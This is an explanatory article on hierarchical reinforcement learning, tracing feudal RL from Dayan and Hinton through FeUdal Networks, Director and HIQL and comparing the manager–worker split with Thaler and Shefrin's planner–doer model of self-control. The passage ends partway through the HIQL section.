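# Manager–worker hierarchical reinforcement learning compared with the planner–doer model of self-control

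## Reinforcement learning with two levels of control

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides control between two levels. A high-level policy, the manager, sets a target at regular intervals, and a low-level policy, the worker, chooses the actions and earns reward for hitting the target. In economics, Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin similarly described a person as a farsighted planner who tries to govern a doer who cares only about the present. In both models, the part that acts can do well by its own measure while the whole does badly. It is less clear whether this is the same failure in both cases.

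### A maze with four rooms

Most of the vocabulary can be explained with a small maze that Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) used for their experiments in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. Walls divide a grid into four rooms, and each room has two hallway cells leading out of it. A program starts in the upper left corner and must reach a goal cell. The cell it occupies is the *state*. In every state it has four *actions*: up, down, left and right. The chosen move works two times in three, and otherwise the program moves in one of the other three directions. If a wall is in the way, it stays put. After each action the environment returns a number called the *reward*, which here is +1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

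A *policy* gives, for each state, the probability of choosing each action. Learning means changing the policy so that it collects more reward over time, and "over time" needs a definition. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, adds up all future rewards after shrinking each one according to its delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

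Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ⁻¹. The textbook calls a learner "myopic" when γ = 0, because only the next reward counts, and says it becomes "farsighted" as γ approaches 1. The four-room maze uses γ = 0.9, so a reward twenty steps away is worth about 14% as much as the same reward one step away. The *value* of a state is the discounted sum of rewards that a program can expect from that state onward under a given policy.

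States, actions, rewards and the probabilities that connect them make up a *Markov decision process* if the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The description of the state must therefore include enough information to meet this condition. If the goal were behind a locked door, for example, the state would have to record whether the program has the key as well as the cell number.

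### Why distant reward makes learning slow

Until the program reaches the goal by chance, it receives no reward and no action looks better than any other. This is called the exploration problem. After the first success, the program must determine which of its many moves led to the reward, which is called the credit assignment problem.

Many learning methods pass value backwards. The value of a cell equals the next expected reward plus γ times the value of whichever cell comes next. Sutton and colleagues ran this calculation on the four-room maze, with the goal in a hallway and every other cell starting at zero. Each sweep extended the region of correct values outward by one cell, so after two sweeps most of the maze was still at zero.

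Discounting also makes good and bad moves harder to tell apart far from the goal. Suppose for simplicity that moves always work and the reward arrives on reaching a goal d steps away. A step in the right direction is then worth γᵈ⁻¹. A step in the wrong direction wastes two moves, one out and one back, so it is worth γᵈ⁺¹. The difference is γᵈ⁻¹(1 − γ²). For γ = 0.9, this is about 0.12 at five steps from the goal and 0.003 at forty, which is hard for a learner to detect in noisy estimates. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) make the general point in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* that with rare reward and discounting, the relative advantage of any single action shrinks exponentially with distance.

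Removing the discount does not solve the problem. In one of the textbook's exercises, a maze robot gets +1 for escaping and nothing otherwise, with no discounting, and it never gets better at escaping. It receives the same +1 whether it escapes after ten steps or ten thousand, so the reward doesn't favour speed. A reward of −1 for every step fixes this, but long tasks remain hard, as *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) showed with a toy combination lock. The lock is a row of states with two buttons in each. The correct button moves the program one state forward, the wrong one sends it back to the start, and every step gives a reward of −1. One learner updated each estimate from the estimate one step later, and another from the estimate 64 steps later. Both were learning the same correct values, but the second had 64 times fewer links in its chain of estimates.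 As the lock grew from 256 states to 4,096, the one-step learner's performance fell faster because small errors in its estimates accumulated at each link.

The same group then gave four standard methods up to a billion recorded steps of simulated robot behaviour, a thousand times the usual amount. No method solved all four tasks, and all four failed completely on the hardest, which involves moving eight cubes. Making one method's networks up to 35 times larger didn't fix this. Because the programs learned offline, from recordings, they never had to find the goal themselves. Distance therefore seems to be a separate problem from exploration.

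### What a subgoal every few steps changes

If a manager chooses a nearby cell every ten steps and a worker moves to it, a route of two hundred steps takes twenty manager decisions, and the worker's target is never more than ten steps away.

The gap between good and bad choices is larger at both levels. When the worker is ten steps from its target, the gap between a right and a wrong move is about 0.07, roughly 24 times the gap for a single-level learner at forty steps. The manager's reward is still forty steps away and discounted as heavily as before. But a wrong subgoal adds twenty steps, ten out and ten back, while a wrong move adds two, so the gap between the manager's good and bad choices is between four and five times larger than the single-level learner's. The manager's chain of estimates also has far fewer links.

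In the four-room maze, Sutton and colleagues supplied ready-made routines for walking to each hallway. Correct values then spread room by room and reached every state after two sweeps. When the program had to learn by trial and error instead, the routines brought it to the goal much sooner, from the first attempt onward. Park and colleagues found something comparable at scale. A method that shortened the task for both value estimates and the policy generally did best on their robot problems.

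Zhou and colleagues add a reason unrelated to reward. Workers often learn from recordings in which some later state is treated as the goal. The further off that state is, the less it tells you about the action taken now. For example, a robot can place three objects in six different orders and end with the same arrangement, so a picture of that arrangement doesn't show which object to grab first. To test this, they had a perfect planner give nearby subgoals to policies trained on goals at various distances. Policies trained purely by imitating long stretches did badly even on these nearby subgoals, while policies trained with reinforcement learning did better. A good manager therefore cannot fully make up for a worker trained on goals at the wrong distances.

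This approach has limits. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal from a hallway to the middle of a room, planning with the hallway routines alone could never completely solve the task, because the routines only go to hallways. They had to put the single-step actions back in. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of a more basic problem. If a learner judges behaviour only on fixed-length pieces, good and bad policies can become indistinguishable, even in a simple problem and with unlimited data. For example, if two corridors are identical for ten steps but one leads to the goal and the other to a dead end, a learner that sees only those ten steps can't tell them apart. The worker can therefore safely be judged on short stretches only as long as the manager takes account of what happens beyond them.

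How much of the benefit comes from the shorter problem is also unsettled. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) traced most of it to exploration, because a program that keeps one target for a while explores more widely than one that chooses again at each step. Single-level programs that explored in a similar way could solve tasks they otherwise failed. But exploration can't explain the gains that Park and colleagues got from recordings, so both effects are probably real, and which one matters more depends on whether the program has to gather its own data.

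### Three ways to divide the work

One of three common designs gives the manager a menu of ready-made sub-policies, called *options*. Sutton and colleagues define an option by a policy, a condition for stopping and a set of states in which it may start. In their example of opening a door, the policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it; the option stops when the door is open, and it can start only where there is a door. The maze has eight options, two for each room. An ordinary action counts as an option that lasts one step, so the manager can mix the two freely. The weakness of this design is that a ready-made option may not suit the situation. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, imagine a door that sticks and needs an odd push and jiggle. A rigid door-opening skill fails there, though a policy free to choose every movement might succeed.

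A second design replaces the menu with one general worker. The worker's policy takes the state and a goal as inputs, and the same network is used for every goal. In the maze, the manager could set any cell as the goal, including cells that have no routine written for them. The goal is part of the worker's situation, and the textbook describes layered robots in the same way, with high-level decisions as part of the lower agent's state. The drawbacks are that the worker must be competent over the whole range of goals and that nothing prevents the manager from choosing one the worker can't reach.

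In the remaining design, the manager, or a designer on its behalf, sets what the worker is rewarded for, and the worker learns whatever behaviour earns that reward. Klissarov and colleagues describe a robot that gets a positive signal whenever it is holding an object and learns to grasp from that signal alone. A goal given as an input steers the worker as it acts, whereas a reward shapes the behaviour it learns during training. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes the manager as rewarding the worker to guide its learning. The idea goes back to the feudal reinforcement learning of Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton (1993), in which workers earn reward for carrying out the manager's commands, whether or not doing so helps the manager. Many later systems give the worker a subgoal as an input and also reward the worker for reaching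 it.

### Two rewards and one intent

Once the worker has its own reward, the system has two. The *task reward* comes from the environment and defines success at the whole task. The *subgoal reward* goes to the worker for meeting its subgoal, whether or not that helps the task. The subgoal's *intent* is what it was for, namely more task reward, and this connects the two rewards. Intent in this sense doesn't require a conscious purpose. A manager has one if its training has favoured a certain doorway because going there tended to lead to reward.

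Reaching a subgoal can stop leading to the task reward. Suppose a locked door blocks the goal and the key is on the floor of the second room. Early in training, the worker's indirect route to the far doorway happens to cross the key, which leads to reward, so the manager learns to choose that doorway as the subgoal. Then the worker finds a shorter path that misses the key. It still earns its full subgoal reward, but the door to the goal stays locked because the worker hasn't picked up the key.

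In their textbook, Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding an agent for reaching subgoals. They say a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, not for taking pieces, because it might otherwise find a way to take pieces and still lose the game. Designers of manager–worker systems deliberately depart from this advice because reward for the final result alone comes too rarely and too late to learn from. As a safeguard, the manager is still trained on the task reward and can stop setting subgoals that don't increase it. How well this works depends on what the manager can observe and how precisely it can specify subgoals.

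### Principals and agents, planners and doers

Economists would recognise the set-up as a *principal–agent problem*. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act on its behalf. The agent has aims of its own, or knows things that the principal doesn't, and the principal cannot watch or dictate every move. An owner who hires someone to run a shop is in this position. So is a boss who pays by the number of calls answered and gets a great many very short calls. The principal can lay down rules about what the agent may do, or offer incentives that make the desired behaviour worth the agent's while. (The word "agent" is a trap here. In reinforcement learning it usually means the whole learning program; in economics it means the party that acts for someone else, which in a two-level system would be the worker.)

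Shefrin and Thaler (1977) applied this problem to a single person in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, which used the theory of agency to model a person as an organization. The published version, Thaler and Shefrin (1981), likens the inner conflict to the one between a firm's owners and the executives who run it. Shefrin (2025) calls the model the first formal one in economics to treat individual decisions as the work of two systems. The doer chooses current behaviour. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), the doer considers only current utility, while the planner cares about utility over a lifetime. In a Nobel lecture published by Chicago Booth, Thaler illustrated the conflict with a bowl of cashew nuts. Guests at a dinner party had eaten half the bowl before the meal, and when Thaler took it away to the pantry, they thanked their host. They could have stopped eating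 on their own, but were glad to lose the choice. Removing the bowl is the kind of rule a principal might impose on an agent. The planner's other tool is something like guilt, which acts as an incentive by making each nut less enjoyable.

Both models have one part that looks ahead and another that acts, and in both the acting part can get what it is after at the expense of the whole. The shared terms "myopic" and "farsighted" also suggest that a worker that meets its subgoal but fails the task is like a person who gives in to temptation. One difference is that the worker that walked past the key met exactly the subgoal its manager had set, while the guest who keeps eating is doing what the planner wanted to prevent.

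## Feudal reinforcement learning and its two hiding rules

In the locked-door example, the worker earned its full reward for a walk that left the goal out of reach. Dayan and Hinton deliberately chose to reward workers this way in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992). They modelled their system on a feudal fiefdom, in which each lord has absolute power over those directly below and answers to the lord directly above. The system has more than two levels, so every level between the top and the bottom is a worker for the level above and a manager for the level below. Only the bottom level moves through the environment.

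### Quarters within quarters

Their example is a maze of 8 by 8 cells with a U-shaped barrier and a goal whose location the program must learn. The top level treats the whole maze as one region. The next level divides it into quarters, the one after that divides each quarter into four blocks of 2 by 2 cells, and the lowest level is the 64 single cells. Every region larger than a cell has a manager, which gives commands to the four regions inside it.

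There are five commands. North, south, east and west tell a region's manager to get the program into the neighbouring region of the same size. The fifth, which Dayan and Hinton write as an asterisk, means to search for the goal without leaving the region. The command for the whole maze is always to search, since there is nowhere else to go. A single cell gets only the four moves, because there is nothing to search inside it.

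Each manager learns by *Q-learning*, a standard single-level learning method. The manager estimates the result of taking each action in each state and then acting as well as possible. It corrects this estimate, called a Q value, a little after each try. In this maze the Q values are path lengths, so lower values are better.

A manager's estimates depend on which of its four regions the program is in and on the command the manager has received from above. The command is therefore part of the lower level's state, so the same block under "go south" and under "search here" counts as two states, each with its own estimates. These separate estimates let a worker learn which choices earn reward under each command. The worker can thus learn to obey commands that have no meaning at first, and a command's eventual meaning is just its effect on the worker's choices.

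Suppose the program is in column 6, row 6 of the small maze, counting rows from the bottom, and the top manager has told the quarter's manager to go south. The quarter's manager compares its estimates of the path to the two blocks just across its southern border and tells the current block's manager to go south as well. The block's manager picks a single-cell move, and the program steps down to row 5. The program is still in the same block, so the block's manager chooses again. The next step down, into row 4, takes the program out of the cell, the block and the quarter at once, which completes the orders at all three levels.

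Once a manager has given a command, control returns to it only when the program crosses a boundary that the manager can see. For the top manager, that means leaving the quarter in any direction. Some commands would therefore never end. If the order is to search here and the goal is in another quarter, an obedient worker will stay and search forever. Dayan and Hinton say that such cases require a time-out. (The sentence about this is in the authors' own copy of the paper but not in the printed proceedings.)

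### Reward hiding

*Reward hiding* means that a manager rewards its worker for doing what it was told, "whether or not this satisfies the commands of the super-managers", the level above the manager. A worker that misses its subgoal gets no reward, even if its actions happened to achieve the manager's own goal, while a worker that meets its subgoal is rewarded even if the manager was wrong to set it. For example, suppose the manager orders the worker south when the goal is in the east. The worker is rewarded if it goes south, but not if it strays into the eastern quarter and lands on the goal.

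Rewarding workers for obeying even mistaken orders lets the lower levels learn before the upper levels have learned anything useful. Early in training, most commands are poor choices for reaching the goal. If the worker's reward depended on the goal, it would almost never be rewarded, which is the exploration problem again. With reward hiding, a worker that went south when told to has learned how to go south, which will be useful later, when that order helps reach the goal. Dayan and Hinton point out that low levels can become quite competent before the system first reaches its highest goal.

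The commands stay distinct because the manager doesn't reward the worker for disobeying, even when the worker happens to reach the goal. If the worker were sometimes rewarded for going east when told to go south, it would start to learn where the goal is, and the "south" command would gradually stop producing southward movement.

Later writers often give a shorter definition. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses the term for the principle that only the top manager sees the reward from the environment. This definition follows from Dayan and Hinton's rule but leaves out what the worker is rewarded for instead.

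A hierarchy can learn without reward hiding. Dayan and Hinton describe independent work by Jameson (1992) on balancing an upended pole. In one version the lower level earned reward for following the upper level's commands, and in another both levels received the same reward from the world. Both versions learned to balance the pole for long periods. With several workers acting at the same time, Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies*, found that workers rewarded for meeting subgoals did substantially better and scaled better than agents sharing a single reward, as long as the manager had an adequate set of subgoals to choose from. But strict reward hiding can also slow learning. When Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, added some task reward to the worker's subgoal reward in a small grid, the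 system learned faster.

Reward hiding also makes the worker unusual by economists' standards. Unlike a hired shopkeeper, a feudal worker has no aim except the reward its manager gives, so the manager never has to offset a competing aim. The manager can still give the wrong command, and the worker has no incentive to correct it.

### Information hiding

Under *information hiding*, a manager sees the state only at the level of detail at which it chooses commands. A worker doesn't see what task its manager received from above, and a manager doesn't see which choices its worker made to carry out a command. The manager still needs to know whether the worker satisfied the command, and it needs some measure of the effort this took, such as the length of the path.

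The benefit is that there are fewer Q values to learn. In a maze of 32 by 32 cells, it takes five rounds of quartering to reach single cells. The top manager has only 20 Q values to learn, one for each of five commands in each of four quarters. The bottom level has 1,024 cells, with four moves to compare under each of the five commands that the level directly above might have received, which makes 20,480 Q values. If the bottom level also had to distinguish the commands in force higher up, there would be 625 combinations of commands instead of five, and about 2.6 million Q values.

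Even with information hiding, the whole hierarchy has about 29,000 Q values, roughly seven times the 4,096 that ordinary Q-learning needs for the same maze. Hiding limits the hierarchy's growth, but if the feudal system learns faster than ordinary Q-learning, it must be for some reason other than having fewer Q values.

### Learning only from obeyed commands

In Dayan and Hinton's system, when the program crosses a boundary, the manager at that level can update its estimate for the command it gave only if the lower levels all did what they were told.

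Suppose the top manager orders the program south, but the worker goes west by mistake and finds the goal there. Without the restriction, the manager would record a success for "south" and give the same order next time. As the worker got better at going south, the order would take the program further from the goal. *Theoretical Remarks on Feudal Hierarchies* (Carvalho, Melo and Santos, 2023) describes the opposite mistake, in which a manager sets a suitable goal early in training but the worker fails to reach it, so the good decision gets too little credit. In both cases, the worker's errors would distort what the manager learns about the maze.

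The restriction prevents the managers from using much of the early experience. Dayan and Hinton found that their system at first learned entirely from the bottom up. Later, the upper levels began to learn the right commands and to direct the lower ones. This helped because the coarse levels have far fewer states, so it is easier to work out what to do there.

A worker can never obey an impossible command, so such commands never produce an episode the manager may learn from. Yet the system eventually stops giving them, which suggests that a time-out counts against the command in some way, but Dayan and Hinton don't explain how.

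### The maze experiment

Dayan and Hinton tested the system on a maze of 32 by 32 cells and compared it with ordinary one-step Q-learning. At intervals during training, they measured the average number of steps each program took to reach the goal over all possible test locations. The feudal system took more steps than Q-learning at first and far fewer later.

They attributed the slow start to wasted actions. Many low-level moves didn't carry out the command from above, and the system also had to learn not to try impossible moves or search in the wrong places. The later speed came from better exploration. Once a high level had identified the part of the maze likely to contain the goal, it could send the program there without exploring every cell on the way. In tests on mazes of different sizes, the more complex the task was, the fewer rounds of training the feudal system needed to overtake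 ordinary Q-learning.

They then moved the goal, and the pattern was similar. The feudal system was slow to stop searching in the old place, but then explored efficiently because its lower levels had already learned how to move around. Ordinary Q-learning had learned only how to reach one target, while the feudal system had also learned moves that it didn't need for the current goal, such as getting from one quarter to another that was not on the route.

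These results are weak evidence of how large the advantage is. Dayan and Hinton warn that they made little effort to optimise the learning parameters and that the comparison should be interpreted with care. Poor settings could have held back either program. Later work gives the moved-goal result some support. Manenti and Iannelli trained a two-level system on one goal and then moved the goal to a different room. The worker kept using what it had already learned while the manager explored. This system needed about 6,800 episodes to settle on a good solution, 21% fewer than the roughly 8,600 needed by one that started from scratch. They hadn't tuned their settings either, but both of their programs had the same design, so the difference is easier to attribute to what the worker had learned.

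The feudal system did not always find the shortest path. After it had learned to reach a goal in column 3, row 3 of the small maze, its moves were generally correct except to the right of the barrier. In column 8, row 5, it went north when south would have been better. Dayan and Hinton attribute this to how they divided the space. That cell is in the bottom row of an upper quarter, and the goal is in the diagonally opposite quarter. The top manager can't distinguish between cells within a quarter, so it gives the same command for all sixteen. If leaving sideways is best for most of them, the cells along the southern edge get that command too, and a perfectly obedient worker there will always take the detour, even where crossing the southern border would be shorter.

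### Limits of the design

The system needs a sensible way to divide up the states. Dayan and Hinton call their quartering fairly arbitrary, but say that performance would suffer if the large regions weren't made up of adjacent small ones. They also list three problems that remain even with a good division.

Every worker has to learn every subtask its manager might set, including those that don't help with the current goal. Dayan and Hinton say this can be very inefficient for some tasks, and they recommend the method mainly for environments where the tasks can change. The extra learning helped, for example, when the goal was moved.

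A worker could also sometimes do better if it knew the task one level further up. If the block's manager knew that the quarter had orders to go south, it could skip a roundabout instruction from its own manager. But the same argument applies to every higher level. If each worker knew the tasks at all of them, it would face a state space as large as the whole problem, and the hierarchy would have no point.

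Dayan and Hinton consider the loss of the Markov property more serious. At a coarse level, the future depends on details that the manager can't see. If a wall runs down the middle of a quarter, for example, the program may be able to reach one neighbouring quarter from the left half and a different one from the right. The manager sees the same state in both cases, so it can't learn when a given command will work. This can make a problem insoluble. Dayan and Hinton suggest combining their system with a method by Moore and Atkeson that detects such cases and switches to a finer resolution.

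Someone also has to choose the commands and their rewards before feudal Q-learning begins, according to *Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier survey with the same title as the overview. The manager learns when to give a command, but not what counts as obeying it. Choosing commands is easy in a maze, since "north" makes sense at every scale. Robertson (2005), in a student thesis titled *Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning to Balance Conflicting Sub-Problems*, tried the method on a harder task, in which a simulated creature had to eat, drink, rest and repair its shelter. Seven variables described the creature's state, and splitting each in half gave 128 high-level states. The task had no obvious equivalent of "north", so Robertson let each command name one of these states as the target, but many of the targets were impossible to reach from the creature's current state.

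By Robertson's count, this system had up to 29 million estimates to learn, compared with 225,000 for a single-level learner. It did much worse than the single-level learner, even on a simplified version of the task, and raising the time-out from 5 steps to 50 didn't help. Robertson mainly blames the number of commands. But the test was hard for the method because the task had no natural end and Robertson had to invent an untried way of rewarding the manager.

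Dayan and Hinton proposed that a manager could record which states tend to follow one another and use the states it has observed as goals for its workers, instead of relying on commands chosen in advance. Later deep-learning systems set goals of roughly this kind.

### What later proofs cover

Dayan and Hinton gave no proof that their system settles on a good solution. Dietterich, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, objected that it "does not converge to any well-defined optimal policy". Dietterich's own method converges to a *recursively optimal* policy, in which the policy for each subtask is the best one given the policies of the subtasks below it. The overall solution can still be poor, because the best complete plan may require a policy that is not the best for some subtask on its own. The problem arises when a subtask can end in more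 than one state. For example, "go south" can end with the program leaving a region through any open cell along the border. The worker learns the quickest way out, though a slightly longer one might leave it better placed for the next command.

Others have since proved that two-level versions of the feudal method converge. Carvalho and colleagues treat each level as a separate decision process, with the manager's process depending on how the worker behaves. They showed that small changes in the worker's policy cause only small changes in the manager's problem. If the worker's policy converges, even to a poor one, the manager's problem does too, and Q-learning then finds the best commands for that worker. The same argument extends to any number of levels.

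Manenti and Iannelli analysed both levels learning at once and proved convergence when, among other conditions, the worker learns on a faster timescale than the manager. They also interpret the end point as an equilibrium of a two-player game. Neither level can improve its own result by changing only its own policy, and the manager has chosen its commands anticipating how the worker will respond. Each level's result is measured by its own reward, so the worker can be at its optimum even when the task reward is low.

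Proofs of this kind show where learning ends up, but not whether different workers that satisfy the same commands would serve the manager equally well. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions for this, based on the gap between the subgoal reward a worker earns and the most it could earn. The worker's probabilities of ending in each state must differ from those of a perfect worker by at most twice this gap in total, and the task reward it collects on the way must differ by at most the gap. Under these conditions, a worker that earns close to the maximum subgoal reward also serves the manager almost as well as a perfect worker would.

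These conditions are easy to violate. If one exit gives the worker a reward of 1 and another gives 0.99, a worker that always takes the second earns nearly the maximum reward but always ends up in the wrong place. The locked-door example also violates them, because a worker with the key and a worker without it can earn the same subgoal reward but leave the manager in different situations. Jonsson and colleagues argue that without some such conditions, learning both levels at once has no well-defined solution, and that earlier work had ignored the issue.

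When the conditions hold and rewards are rare, the hierarchical method also has a proven advantage in speed. Its upper limit on the number of episodes is lower than the comparable single-level method's by a factor equal to the number of high-level states. In a maze where each room is one such state, a hundred rooms would make the limit a hundred times lower. In tests with rooms of 3 by 3 cells, the single-level method became too slow to run at 11 by 11 rooms, while the hierarchical one went up to 18 by 18. But this advantage depends on all the subtasks following the same rules of movement, so that a step learned in one room counts in every other. In Dayan and Hinton's maze, each region's manager learns separately, so the result doesn't explain why their system was fast.

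In all three analyses, the manager also sees the full state, so they omit part of information hiding and avoid the problem that worried Dayan and Hinton most. Jonsson and colleagues leave a manager that sees only coarse states to future work, because it wouldn't know exactly where in a region its worker starts.

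## How later systems state and reward subgoals

A program that plays a video game from the screen, or makes a robot walk by turning its joints, has no equivalent of Dayan and Hinton's compass commands. Its designers therefore have to make several decisions that were unnecessary in the maze.

Later systems need a space in which to state subgoals. This space could be x–y coordinates on the floor, the full state (a whole camera image, for instance), or a shorter list of features that a network has learned to extract. The mapping from full states to such features is called the *subgoal representation*, and the manager can't set subgoals in terms of anything this mapping leaves out.

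Designers of later systems must also decide how long a subgoal lasts. Dayan and Hinton's commands ended when the program crossed a boundary, but many later systems replace the subgoal after a fixed number of steps, often eight or ten. A worker will rarely match a target image or coordinate exactly, so its reward usually depends on how close it gets. Finally, later designers have disagreed about whether the worker should also receive the task reward, which reward hiding rules out.

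### FeUdal Networks: subgoals as directions

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, applied the feudal idea to deep neural networks that play from the screen image. The manager converts what is on the screen into a vector s, which is a point in a state space that it learns for itself. A subgoal g is a direction in that space. The worker's subgoal reward at step t is

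r = (1/c) Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), summed over i = 1 to c.

Here sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ is the movement over the last i steps, and gₜ₋ᵢ is the direction the manager set i steps ago. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. With c = 10, the reward is the average of this cosine over the last ten subgoals. The manager sets a new direction at every step, but the worker acts on the sum of recent directions, which changes gradually.

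Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a worker can more reliably shift the state in a given direction than reach an arbitrary state. The same direction is also useful in many states. In the submarine game Seaquest, one learned direction made the worker surface for air. But the cosine ignores distance, so a tiny movement in the right direction earns as much reward as a large one.

The manager learns from the task reward alone, by the rule

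change in gₜ ∝ (R − V) ∇cos(sₜ₊c − sₜ, gₜ).

R is the discounted task reward that followed, V is the reward the manager had predicted, and ∇ is the adjustment to the manager's network that would increase the cosine. The rule turns the subgoal towards the direction in which the program moved if R is greater than V, and away from it if R is smaller.

The FeUdal Networks rule lets a manager learn from episodes in which the worker does not follow its subgoal. When Dayan and Hinton's worker was given the subgoal of going south and found the goal in the west, the manager had to discard the episode. The FeUdal Networks rule would turn the subgoal towards the west. The rule is sound if the worker's movements scatter around the directions it is given, which is roughly true of a trained worker but not of a new one.

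Every part of the system is differentiable, so Vezhnevets and colleagues could have trained it *end to end*, with the task reward adjusting the worker's network and, through the subgoal, the manager's. They decided against this because g would then be an internal quantity that could take on any meaning that helped the worker's next action. In their design, no training signal passes from the worker to the manager. The same network did significantly worse when they trained it end to end without a subgoal reward. A version whose subgoals were positions instead of directions also did significantly worse.

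The two levels can also have different discount factors. In one game, the worker's was 0.99 and the manager's was 0.999, so a reward 500 steps away kept less than 1% of its value for the worker but about 61% for the manager. This is the closest the system comes to a short-sighted doer under a farsighted planner, though the designers chose both discount factors.

### The 2017 results

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game notorious for its deadly traps and rare rewards. To get out of the first room, the player has to fetch a key and open a door. FeUdal Networks learned to do this in fewer than 200 million training steps and went on to score up to 2,600 points. A single-level network with a similar number of parameters needed more than 300 million steps to solve the first room, then made no further progress until about 900 million. Two of the subgoals that FeUdal Networks learned corresponded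 to the ladder and the key, which earlier researchers had supplied as subgoals by hand.

Results on the other Atari games were mixed. FeUdal Networks was far ahead on Ms. Pacman, Amidar and Gravitar, and beat the other agents on Frostbite by a factor of seven. It tied on Hero and Space Invaders and lost on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that long-term credit assignment doesn't matter much in Seaquest and Breakout. In a set of 3D mazes that required memory, such as finding a hidden platform again from a new starting point, FeUdal Networks learned faster than the single-level network and ended with higher rewards.

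These scores are averages over the best five of 100 runs with randomly drawn settings, so they show how well each method performed when well tuned. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but later systems kept the basic design of a manager that learns its own subgoal space and a worker with a graded reward.

### Director: subgoals inside a learned simulator

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced Director, a system built around a *world model*, which is a learned simulator of the environment. The model compresses the history of camera images into a vector of 1,024 numbers and predicts how this vector and the task reward will change after each action. The manager and worker policies both train on sequences the model generates.

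Choosing all 1,024 numbers of a subgoal directly would be a very hard control problem for the manager, so Director uses a second network to compress each vector into a code of eight symbols, each with eight possible values. This leaves about 17 million codes, and the manager can choose the symbols separately. It picks a code every eight steps, and a decoder expands the code into a full vector g for the worker. The world model can also turn g into a picture, so people can see the subgoal. In Pong, the subgoal was often just a screen with a higher score.

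Director's manager receives the task reward plus a small bonus for exploration. The bonus is the compression network's error in reconstructing the current state. This error is larger for unfamiliar states, so the bonus favours subgoals that lead to them.

The worker earns reward only for approaching g:

r = (g · s) / m², where m is the larger of the lengths of g and s.

If s has the same length as g, the reward equals the cosine. If s points in the right direction but is only half as long, the reward is 0.5. Hafner and colleagues included length because, with an ordinary cosine, the worker could earn high rewards by staying near the origin of the space, where a small movement is enough to point in any direction. It would then satisfy one subgoal after another without moving far.

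A subgoal lasts eight steps but can take many more to reach. The worker estimates value beyond the eighth step as if the subgoal would stay the same, so the worker can learn to head for distant subgoals. In practice, the manager often learned to choose the most distant subgoals the worker could reach.

Hafner and colleagues tested Director on tasks with very rare rewards. In one set, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze using only a first-person camera and sensor readings from its joints, and it was rewarded only while touching the goal. Dreamer, a single-level learner with the same kind of world model, succeeded only in the smallest of four mazes. Plan2Explore, a single-level learner with an exploration bonus, made some early progress there, but its chaotic movements often flipped the robot over. Director learned to reach the goal reliably in all four mazes.

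In another set of tasks, the program moved a square over coloured pads and earned reward only after stepping on all of them in the right order. Dreamer sometimes succeeded with three pads. Plan2Explore earned some reward with four, did poorly with five and failed completely with six. Director found the right order every time.

### Should the worker also see the task reward?

FeUdal Networks and Director differ on whether the worker receives the task reward. The worker in FeUdal Networks maximises R + αRᴵ, where R is the task reward, Rᴵ is the subgoal reward and α is a weight that Vezhnevets and colleagues drew at random between 0 and 1. The worker therefore gets the full task reward whatever the value of α. In Gravitar and Amidar, runs with a high α tended to score better, but in other games the best α could be lower. When Vezhnevets and colleagues removed the worker's task reward, the system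 did worse than the full version but better than the version trained end to end.

Hafner and colleagues object that a worker with access to the task reward might solve the task on its own, which makes it hard to tell what the manager contributes. They also see no clear advantage for FeUdal Networks over a single-level network. That seems too harsh given the results on Montezuma's Revenge, and the end-to-end comparison suggests that training the levels separately did help. But they are right that good scores alone don't show that the subgoals were useful.

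Director avoids this problem by giving the worker no task reward. It still learned a wide range of standard tasks, including playing many Atari games and controlling simulated robots, but performed somewhat worse than Dreamer. Hafner and colleagues then gave the worker the task reward as well, at half the weight of the subgoal reward, which closed the gap. On 55 Atari games, this version's median score was higher than Dreamer's. They argue that the manager's subgoals can be too coarse to specify some details, and that the task reward lets the worker fill them in.

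The missing key in the locked-door maze is a detail of this kind. A worker that also earned task reward could learn to take the route that crosses the key, depending on its discount factor. In most of the Atari experiments, the worker in FeUdal Networks had a discount factor of 0.95, which reduces a reward 100 steps away to about 0.6% of its value. If the goal were that far beyond the key, the worker could easily gain more from a slightly shorter path to the subgoal that missed the key. Adding task reward therefore best helps the worker serve a subgoal's purpose when that reward comes soon.

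Training a worker partly on task reward ties it more closely to the task it learned. A worker trained only on subgoals can serve a new task without unlearning the old one, which was an advantage when Dayan and Hinton moved the goal.

### HIQL: both levels from one value function

FeUdal Networks and Director learn by acting. In *HIQL*, Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) instead trained a manager and a worker offline, from recordings without rewards. Their method, Hierarchical Implicit Q-Learning, treats any state as a possible goal and gives a reward of −1 for every step until the program reaches it. It learns one value function, V(s, g), which without discounting is minus the number of steps needed to get from s to g.

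Both policies come from this function. Suppose a recording passes through state sₜ and reaches sₜ₊ₖ after k steps. HIQL scores sₜ₊ₖ as a subgoal on the way to the final goal g, and the recorded move to sₜ₊₁ as a step towards that subgoal:

manager: V(sₜ₊ₖ, g) − V(sₜ, g)

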